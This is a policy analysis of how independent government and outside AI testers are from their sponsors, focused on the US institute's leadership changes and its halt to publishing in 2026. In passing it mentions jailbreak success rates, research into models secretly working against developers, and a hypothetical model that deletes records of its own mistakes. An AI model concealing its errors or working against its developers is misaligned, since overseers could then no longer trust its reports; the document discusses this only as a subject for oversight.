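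An AI safety institute could divide its work in a similar way. By early 2025 the UK institute was drafting "capability thresholds", levels of ability that would indicate severe risk and might trigger stricter regulation. Ministers should decide how much danger the public should accept, because that is a political question, while testers should determine whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung described the institute's role along these lines in *Our First Year*, writing that its tests gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene".

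Lutnick's instructions are harder to classify. The focus on "demonstrable risks" is a choice about which questions to study, but it could still bias the overall picture of risk. Testers cannot demonstrate some dangers until they look for them, so an institute that looks only where a danger is already clear will tend to confirm what people already know.

The task of resisting foreign regulation goes further, because it is a policy goal that has little to do with measurement. If testers found that an American model could guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon, a foreign government could cite the finding to justify new rules, and the same institute would have to argue against them. Even if no one ordered a false answer, the staff would know which answer would make the rest of their work easier. There is no sign that this pressure has changed any particular result, but it gives outsiders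 a reason to wonder whether it has, which is a loss of credibility in the sense that Cash and colleagues use.

The division between setting questions and answering them does not clearly settle who should control publication, because a minister who shelves an accurate report changes neither the question nor the answer. But the argument that elected leaders should be in charge because they are accountable to voters favors publishing most findings, with exceptions for such things as working instructions for a weapon. Voters can hold a leader responsible for ignoring a warning only if they know that testers gave one.

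### The risk that a sponsor mutes the findings

Critics fear that leaders will use a close relationship with advisers to keep bad news from the public, and in 2026 the White House gave them evidence. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the US institute in June to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. White House officials had also told it to take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In November the Associated Press reported that the institute had still not resumed publishing, although members of Congress had been asking why since August.

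None of this shows that anyone altered a result. An official who can stop publication has no need to.

It is less certain that closeness was the cause. The institute was still part of NIST, two levels below the Commerce Secretary's counterparts in the White House, and the order reached it anyway. Supporters of closeness can argue that the White House can silence any executive branch office, wherever its staff sit. But the institute was less distant from the White House than it looked. A senior Commerce official, whose account CNA relayed, said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and another White House official in about April, some two months before the halt, to help manage the institute. At most, the episode suggests that an institute's place on the organisation chart protects it very little, and it gives no reason to expect that moving closer would protect it more.

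Advisers can also soften their findings without an order from the leader. If they depend on the leader's goodwill, they have a reason to save their bluntest warnings for the most serious cases and soften the others, which outsiders would rarely notice. This pressure is probably strongest for officials who hold posts both at an institute and in a leader's office, as Leung did until September 2026.

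Supporters reply that a body far from elected leaders is ignored, while an adviser who is muted in public can at least speak in private. They can point to a national security memorandum that the White House published the same month in 2026. Its section on AI threats mentioned security officials but left out the US institute, as Hindustan Times noted. Cash and colleagues found a similar problem in Texas, where local water managers in the late 1990s were ready to regulate pumping. The managers had few links to the scientists who might have helped, so they lacked the evidence to persuade farmers or to choose among the options.

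This reply is right about isolation, but advisers can talk to a leader without working for one. The Pacific ENSO Applications Center, a partnership of American agencies and universities that forecasts the effects of El Niño, holds regular meetings with island water managers, farmers and emergency officials. These users have no command over the center, but they tell its scientists what information they need and can stop working with it if its forecasts aren't useful. A government could likewise let an institute's director brief the prime minister every week and still forbid ministers to suppress the institute's reports.

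Ilott and Leung seem to have wanted both a direct line to elected leaders and legal protection. Ilott had come straight from Downing Street, yet he and Leung called the government's plan for a statute a critical step towards the "power and independence" that the institute needed. They were endorsing official policy, as civil servants generally do, so this is weak evidence of what they privately thought. But it does show that people who benefited from a direct line saw no contradiction in also asking for legal protection.

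Publication can also give testers influence without a minister's help. According to *Inside the British lab*, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, and security experts widely cited its findings. A hospital's security staff could use those findings whether or not the prime minister had read them.

### Evidence that would separate the two positions

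The record of the advisers closest to leaders would help to decide between supporters and critics of closeness. If closeness works as its supporters say, leaders should have changed many decisions because of these advisers' findings. The advisers' institutes should also have published some findings unwelcome to leaders if the critics are wrong that closeness mutes advisers.

It is difficult to show that testers changed a leader's decision, because an observer needs to know what the leader intended, what the testers reported and what the leader then did. Timing alone can mislead. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to shut foreign users out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most capable models. Transformer found that the government was not heeding its testers, although the order apparently followed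 a test by the US institute. The British evidence was also thin in early 2025, when TIME judged that the country's institute had not yet proved it could use its tests to make AI systems safer. A more convincing case would be a leader who gave up a favoured plan, such as putting a chatbot into public services, after testers found a fault in it.

Publishing an unwelcome finding is a better test of an adviser's independence when the finding is unwelcome to its own government. The British and American finding in 2024 that users could get round the safeguards on Claude was awkward for Anthropic but did little harm to either government. The UK institute's letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026 comes closer to a real test, because the prime minister's own office published it. But a prime minister already considering action on AI may have welcomed the letter. A clearer test would be a published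 report that a minister had tried to block, or one that found serious faults in a system the government had just bought.

Outsiders also need to know which tests took place. By November 2024 the UK institute had evaluated 16 models. One was Google's Gemini Ultra, but the public learned of that test only in January 2025, when TIME reported it from unnamed sources. Two of them said the testers had found no significant new risks. Before that report, outsiders could not have known whether the result was reassuring or alarming. A public list of tests would at least let them ask the responsible minister about unpublished findings.

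## The view that testing should not rest with one government body

In June 2026 a single White House instruction ended the US institute's published assessments. Officials also kept its staff out of meetings between agencies, according to Gold in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, so its findings could hardly circulate inside the government either. Some people conclude that several bodies with different sponsors should do the testing, so that if a minister silences one, another may still publish the finding. They argue that establishing a single body by statute would still leave only one to silence, and that placing it close to the president would still leave it with one sponsor.

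Having several bodies test AI systems makes an unwelcome finding harder to suppress, but it helps much less if they all need the same company's consent to publish. Suppose that three bodies make the same finding, and that each one's sponsor has an even chance of suppressing it. If the sponsors act independently, the chance that all three bodies stay silent is one in eight. If instead the only obstacle is the company's consent, and the company is as likely to refuse as to agree, the chance is one in two.

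### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Most outside testers receive a finished model and report how it performs. Embedded evaluators can also study how the company trained it and question the staff, which may show whether a worrying result was a one-off.

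Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute those redactions in public but may not reveal what it had to remove. On paper, METR has more freedom to publish than the US institute has had since June.

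Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a third level of access between these two, for evaluators who would see less than METR but could publish without approval.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups in November. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing six people there for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish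 it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the access Altman had promised.

Funding varies too. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work and has discussed pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. A group of evaluators went further, arguing in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Accenture seems to fail that stricter test because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic. It may pass Anthropic's test, since one client probably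 accounts for little of such a large firm's income.

Even a nonprofit that pays its own staff depends on the company it evaluates for continued access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. However, a bank cannot choose or remove its inspectors.

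### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of checks, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The company monitors its own models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the problems are fixed.

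The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the work. The Accord does not name a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. Its auditing clauses also do not require anyone to publish the auditor's report. The public might therefore never learn of a report, even if it was thorough and the directors took it seriously.

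A company that dislikes its auditor can also look for a more lenient one. Financial auditing has the same problem, which many countries limit with laws on who may audit a company and penalties for false reports. No such laws or penalties back the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

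Scott Kupor, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, suggested a stronger version in an October interview with CNBC, reported by MeriTalk. Auditors would still report to company boards, but officials would keep the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. Officials would need their own skilled testers to do that, so this plan would still require something like the US institute.

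### Verifiers with a government licence

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that two members of the U.S. House of Representatives released in June 2026, would require outside audits of the largest developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Twice a year, each developer would have to retain an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by the director of the US institute. To get a licence, the auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry.

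The developer would have to give the auditor access to its unredacted records, systems and staff, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The auditor would assess whether the company was adequately controlling catastrophic risks, and would have to describe any limits on what it could examine. If new information overturned a favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell the director.

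The developer would still choose its auditor, but the auditor would also answer to the director, who could revoke its licence on several grounds. One broad ground is that the auditor could not verify whether a developer was controlling the risks. Since the Commerce Secretary appoints the director, an administration that disliked an auditor's reports could use this power to pressure the auditor. The reports would go to the director and be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the draft does not require anyone to publish them.

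State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, provide a way around the director. The president cannot dismiss them, and they could opt in to receive the auditors' reports. If an auditor found that a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to refer the matter to them and to the US Attorney General within seven days. A state could then sue, but its case would have to wait if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation. A federal government with little enthusiasm for its lawsuit could therefore delay a state determined to pursue the case.

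The audit rules would expire after three years. In July, House members introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which is drawn from the draft and includes audits and transparency reports for developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

Amodei went further in a June 2026 essay, calling for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models. The Decoder noted that he based the proposal on American aviation safety, where aircraft must pass inspection before they enter service. Under his plan, several testers would gather evidence, but one agency would still make the decision.

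### Academies and international panels

The US National Academy of Sciences is a private body that Congress chartered in 1863. Government departments commission and pay for many of the studies that it and its sister academies carry out. The academies choose the experts, send the draft to outside reviewers and publish the report, and the department cannot rewrite it. But the department can decline to commission a study or stop paying for one. In August 2017 the Interior Department told the academies to halt a study of the health risks of living near surface coal mines. An academy could review how well companies and governments test AI, but its studies often take more than a year, which is too long to inform a decision about releasing a particular model.

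The International AI Safety Report spreads sponsorship across countries. Governments agreed on it at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. About 30 governments and several international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says, so no single government can remove a sentence. However, the secretariat is part of the UK institute, so a British minister could make the next edition much harder to produce.

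The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against them but could not stop the panel from starting work. However, the panel covers only non-military uses of AI, and governments that dislike its reports can vote for different members when the terms end.

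Both panels assess existing research and have no laboratories for testing new models. Their review by experts from many countries can make a finding harder to dismiss, but other people must first produce and publish that finding.

### One finding, three routes

Suppose a company is about to release a model that sometimes deletes the records of its own mistakes when it works unsupervised. This is bad news for both the company and the government, which has just announced that the model will process welfare claims. The table shows who could keep the finding from reaching the public.

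| Step | Testing unit in a ministry | Auditor hired by the company | International panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | The company can refuse access | The company can refuse access or hire someone else | The panel does not test models |
| Discovering the fault | The minister can order other work | The company can leave such tests out of the contract | Anyone who keeps the evidence private keeps it from the panel |
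| Writing it up | Senior officials can press for softer wording | The company can require redactions | One government can object, but the writers decide |
| Publishing it | The minister can shelve the report | The company can withhold consent, unless it has given up that right | Governments can withdraw money or support |

If the ministry's testers find the fault first, the minister can hold back their report until the welfare project is running. An auditor with METR's terms could still publish the same finding. The company might remove some technical details, but the auditor could tell readers that the company had done so. The minister would then have to explain why the government's own testers had said nothing.

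An auditor with SecureBio's terms would need the company's approval to publish. If the company refused and the minister also shelved the official report, the public would learn nothing and the panel would have nothing to assess. If both allowed publication, the panel might confirm the finding in its next yearly report, but by then the model could have been handling claims for months.

A licence under the House draft might not help either. Any state attorney general who asked for the auditor's report would receive it, whatever the company and the minister wanted. But the audits would concern catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so they would probably not cover missing records in a welfare office.

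Spreading testing across several bodies adds less protection than it seems to, because the company can shut out both the ministry's testers and its own auditor. A law guaranteeing access would do more to fix this than a fourth or fifth tester with a voluntary agreement.

### Tests that only a government can run

Representative Gottheimer, who wants the National Security Agency to review new models, has argued that outside organisations can help developers but cannot replace government testers. According to MeriTalk, he said in November 2026 that these organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances.

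His point about capacity has some merit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents. But government testers are short of people too, since the US institute has only about 30 staff to cover every company. More testing bodies would also compete for the same few specialists, and several weak teams might find fewer problems than one strong team.

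The argument about clearances is harder to answer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that only a government can adequately test whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Testers have to know a secret to recognise it in the model's answer. Likewise, if they ask a model to help design a nuclear weapon, they cannot tell how dangerous its advice is without knowing which parts are correct.

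Supporters of outside testing reply that most questions about a model involve no state secrets. Apollo needs training records and model access to study whether OpenAI's models could deceive their developers. Outsiders can also check whether known tricks defeat a model's safeguards, or whether a company followed its own safety rules. Embedded evaluators may be better placed than officials to do this work. Secrecy also causes problems for government testers. Some officials wanted the National Security Agency to handle model tests, but others warned that its rules on sensitive information would complicate the testing.

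This reply is convincing for the tests it covers, so the need for secrecy does not justify a government monopoly on all testing. But outsiders still could not check some of the gravest risks. A government could give private testers security clearances, as it does with defence contractors, but it could also revoke those of testers whose findings it disliked. For these risks, the best second opinion may come from an allied government with its own classified information and specialists. The UK institute could provide one on American models if the companies and the White House gave it access.

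## How the US institute changed under its sponsors, 2023 to 2026

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US institute lost three leaders, changed its name twice and stopped publishing at least some of its model assessments, though it kept testing models throughout. These changes affected different aspects of its independence. Signed documents or named spokespeople confirm some of the changes, but the evidence for others comes from officials who spoke anonymously, often about rivals in another department.

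| When | What happened | Part of independence | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump revoked the executive order behind the institute | Legal existence | The president's own order |
| February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left | Appointments | The departure itself |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Secretary renamed the institute and reset its priorities | Choice of questions | His published statement |
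| April 2026 | Collin Burns lost the director's post within days | Appointments | Unnamed sources for the reason, a department statement for the replacement |
| May 2026 | An announcement of company agreements disappeared from the website | Publication | Unnamed sources |
| June 2026 | White House officials told the institute to stop publishing model assessments | Publication | Unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | Chris Fall resigned, and the head of NIST became acting director | Appointments | Named spokespeople |
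| September 2026 | The institute took its second new name | Apparently none | A presidential order and NIST's website |
| October and November 2026 | Senior staff reportedly began to answer to the White House | Possibly choice of questions and publication | Unnamed officials |

The export controls on Anthropic's models are missing from the table because they tested the institute's influence and left its independence alone.

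### The first change of president

Republicans and Democrats broadly agreed during the institute's first year that it was important, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. The institute survived when Trump revoked President Biden's order on his first day back in office, probably because the Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST, which has its own legal powers to test technology.

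Kelly, who had led the institute since February 2024, left about two weeks later. New administrations usually bring in their own people, and nothing suggests she left over a finding, so her departure is weak evidence of political pressure. The administration also left the institute out of that month's AI summit in Paris.

In May 2025 the administration planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. A draft press release seen by one of Axios' sources gave it largely the same duties as before. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change in June, the new name no longer included the word "safety", and he had told staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". This is the best documented use of a sponsor's power in this case, because Lutnick put his name to it and gave his reasons.

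The renamed institute could still publish detailed work. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company (NIST, 2025). When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The US government, which competes with China, presumably welcomed these findings, so they don't show whether the institute could have published unwelcome ones.

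### Two accounts of Collin Burns

The Washington Post, citing anonymous accounts of private conversations, reported that Burns started as director on a Monday in April 2026 and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. According to Slashdot's summary of the story, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. The company was then in a bitter dispute with the administration because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. MeriTalk, also citing the Post, reported that the White House removed Burns after realising where he had worked. If so, the White House can't have looked closely at the Commerce Department's choice beforehand.

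The department gave a different account. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by the conservative news site the Daily Signal, that Burns was still completing new-employee paperwork when the department selected Chris Fall instead. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

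In both accounts, the government chose Burns and replaced him within days. They differ on whether he had really started, who made the decision and why. The first difference may be small, since a new employee can begin work before finishing the paperwork, but the other two matter more. The Wall Street Journal's June story, carried by Hindustan Times, also reported that the White House had asked Burns to resign, and that some officials attributed this to the feud with Anthropic. So two newspapers had sources who blamed the White House. The department's account gave no reason for changing its mind, and nobody in the administration seems to have explained the decision under their own name.

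The Post's version is more likely to be right. But even if the department made the decision alone, a sponsor had dropped a director without giving a reason. Burns had been there too briefly to produce a finding anyone could object to. The objection was apparently to his last employer, and that is a problem for an institute that recruits from a handful of AI companies.

### The announcement of 5 May

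Fall's first public success lasted a few days. On 5 May the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after their release. The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in renegotiated form and reflected Lutnick's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Fall said in a statement that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding advanced AI.

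The announcement then disappeared from the website. Gold, reporting for CNN, heard from unnamed sources that the White House had asked for its removal because the text would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. A copy of NIST's public news list from early June does not seem to include the agreements, although it still shows an evaluation of a DeepSeek model from only a few days earlier.

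Deleting the notice apparently left the agreements in force and had a fairly minor effect on the institute's freedom to publish. The deletion is more interesting as evidence that the institute's two sponsors disagreed, since the Commerce Department had published good news about its own testers and the White House had it taken down.

### The June order and the halt to publication

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It created a voluntary review in which companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

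The order gave much of the technical work to other agencies. A letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) describes the arrangement. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. None of the three runs the institute, which had been doing similar tests since 2024. In August, Gold found that AI companies were still unsure which models the review would cover.

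It became public a week later that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had halted publication. The unnamed sources said the halt would last while the administration carried out the order. That was a sensible reason for a pause of some weeks, because a public report on a model's hacking skills could reveal something the security agencies were about to classify. But five months later ABC News reported that the institute still wasn't publishing its research, and by then the reason had become fairly weak.

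Some officials suspected another motive, telling the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. They also complained that the order had a new group do work the institute was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the institute's power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, warned that an overzealous testing process would slow innovation whoever ran it. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, gave the only named response. She didn't deny the halt, but said that the entire administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

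### A small part in the export controls

Within days, the institute had its first real chance to influence a major decision. In mid-June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, and the company took them offline. The government feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards, and assessing such risks is the institute's job.

The decision reached Lutnick by another route. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Lutnick signed the letter that imposed the controls. Politico's list of the seven officials who weighed in at the start, repeated by Transformer, includes Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross but not Fall. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

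The administration defended the controls by saying that Anthropic had left it little choice. "Our hands were tied," an unnamed White House official said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), blaming the company for communicating badly. A source close to Anthropic replied that it had never refused to resolve the issue. The institute's test results play no role in either side's account of the decision to impose the controls.

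The results may have mattered more when the government lifted the controls about two weeks later. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Anthropic said then that the institute's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Such a finding could have helped officials who wanted a way out of the dispute. Transformer credits Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access. Both explanations could be true if the politicians decided to back down and the tests gave them grounds to do so.

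The public knew what the government's testers had concluded only from Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government and had a strong incentive to report the most favourable version. The institute does not seem to have published its own account, and the June instruction presumably prevented it from doing so.

In a similar case at about the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, and later allowed a general release. Transformer found that the institute was only peripherally involved in that decision too.

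### Three months of Chris Fall

Fall resigned on 20 July, about three months after taking over. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that two named Commerce spokespeople confirmed his departure, which makes it one of the best-supported facts in the case. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, replaced him as acting director.

It is less clear why Fall left. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The part of the department's April statement that Mitchell quoted contains no hint of this. It called Fall "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. Both accounts may be accurate if the department kept the arrangement private, or the official may have used "temporary" as a polite word for an appointment that went wrong. The White House had deleted Fall's main announcement,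 stopped his reports and made a major decision largely without his staff, but there is no public evidence that he left over any of this.

The department expected to name a new director within weeks but still had none in early November. An expert close to the administration's discussions told Gold that the job needed someone technical and politically shrewd, with a big enough name to attract staff, and that "you have to be a missionary" to take it. An acting director who also runs a large agency has less time to defend a small unit inside it. Leaving the post empty may therefore weaken the institute as much as dismissing a director would, without requiring anyone to make that decision.

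### What still came out after the halt

The halt was narrower than some of the reporting suggests. On 23 July the American and British institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a study of a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The American institute's page at NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, whose developer released it a week after the press reported the halt.

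The Kimi K3 study does not name the American models it compares with Kimi K3. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the American models averaged 76.2% on a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. Readers therefore can't tell how dangerous any particular American model is, as they can for Kimi K3.

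This pattern would suit a sponsor that wanted to warn the public about foreign models and avoid alarming it about domestic ones. There are also innocent explanations. American companies lend the testers versions with the safeguards switched off and may insist on confidentiality, while anyone can download Kimi K3. Budd's letter cites two of the institute's published evaluations, both also of Chinese models, so the imbalance may have begun before the halt. Nobody outside the government seems to know whether the White House exempted Chinese models from its instruction, approved each report separately or quietly relaxed the rule.

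Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that the institute's latest evaluations no longer included findings on party talking points and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had told the institute to test for both and to publish the results "as appropriate". The omission has an ordinary explanation in the case of Kimi K3, because the testers were doing a preliminary study of hacking skills and the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. Khanna's criticism will be stronger if later reports also leave the subject out.

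### Letters from Congress

Budd, a Republican, wrote to complain on 26 June, and Khanna, a Democrat, did so on 13 August. Budd accepted that the NSA should deal with threats to national security, but asked the White House to let the institute keep publishing as far as possible. He argued that its reports help other researchers and help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Khanna asked for the specific justification for each removal, the deleted announcement and the halt by 1 September. He wrote that the White House had reportedly "ousted" Fall as well as Burns, which went beyond what the Commerce Department had confirmed. No answer seems to have become public by early December. In November, the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

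Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and sent Lutnick a copy. By most accounts, Cairncross and Kratsios had given the order. Khanna wrote to Lutnick, who was formally the right recipient because the institute belongs to the Commerce Department.

### A second new name

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Huston said the government should use a name reflecting "the full promise and opportunities" of the technology, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits.

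NIST complied within a day. It retitled its general AI page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*, and the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The institute's duties appear to be the same. For example, it must still guard against burdensome foreign regulation, and it now helps ensure American dominance of "international SI standards".

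Lutnick's renaming in 2025 came with new instructions, but this renaming apparently didn't, so it is hard to say that it reduced the institute's freedom. The new name may make the institute's work less clear, because "super intelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any person, which is not what the institute tests.

### Closer to the White House

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States in the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs it. The other members Trump named were Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the institute or the Commerce Department.

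About a week later, the news site The Information reported that three senior officials would move from the institute to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA, which carried a summary, could not get a comment from the White House or the Commerce Department. The Information relied on two unnamed officials, each with an interest in the story. One, from the White House, complained of poor coordination, which put the blame on the Commerce Department. The other, a Commerce official, said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in about April to help manage the institute, which spread the responsibility for a difficult half-year.

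The Associated Press account of 8 November differed slightly. It cited two former officials, also unnamed, who said that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. This may be the October plan in practice, with the staff still employed by the Commerce Department. An informal arrangement would suit a White House that wants quick answers, but it leaves Congress no organisation chart to examine, and the Commerce Secretary remains formally responsible for work that others direct.

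Critics of the arrangement, unlike these sources, spoke under their own names. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped such posts would go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thought that putting Clayton and Michael in charge turned model safety into a matter of national security and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He objected to the choice of questions as well as the lack of publication.

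An institute that gains influence through particular people has to rebuild it when they leave, and the US institute lost one of its two new supervisors almost at once. In November, Trump replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. A person familiar with the change said the president thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Stephen Miller had also replaced Wiles, who had helped to end the dispute with Anthropic, as chief of staff.

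On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed the White House Accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to aim for board committees to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no task for the institute in these arrangements. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, had already asked what role government testing would have once companies hired their own evaluators.

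### What continued

The institute's work continued despite the resignations and deletions. Two sources told Transformer in July that staff were testing advanced models as they always had. A team page that NIST (2026) updated on 30 September still lists managing agreements with AI companies among the institute's duties, but says that neither the assessment team nor the partnerships team is hiring. The institute has also stayed in the international network of testing bodies, which has published shared practices for automated evaluations, according to NIST.

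Some findings reached the public through a partner. In October the American company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It was the first test from Scale's partnership with the institute, which began in February 2025. The best of about 30 advanced models answered roughly two-thirds of the questions correctly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. The result is awkward for AI companies in general, but nobody seems to have stopped Scale from releasing it.

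Kratsios, one of the two officials who were to supervise the institute, supported it in public. Two days after Fall resigned, he told a House committee that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". He wanted it to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and said this was hard when private companies paid so much more (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Because he was a senior official speaking on the record, his testimony is better evidence of White House goodwill than any of the anonymous accounts are of hostility. But he was talking about the testing, and an administration can value tests highly and still want to keep the results to itself.

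### Influence, control or both

By one account, the White House helped manage the institute from about April 2026. Over the next three months, White House officials apparently removed a director, deleted an announcement and stopped publication. In the same period, the government made its most drastic decision yet about an American AI company's models, and the institute's tests had little visible effect on that decision. On this evidence, the institute's closeness to the White House let officials control it but gave it hardly any influence.

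That reading has two weak points. It depends on an unnamed Commerce official's statement that Lutnick's invitation came before the halt, and it counts only influence that outsiders can see. The institute may have changed decisions in private or classified discussions, and Transformer reported in July that the institute was expected to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary review. The October arrangement is also too new to judge by its results.

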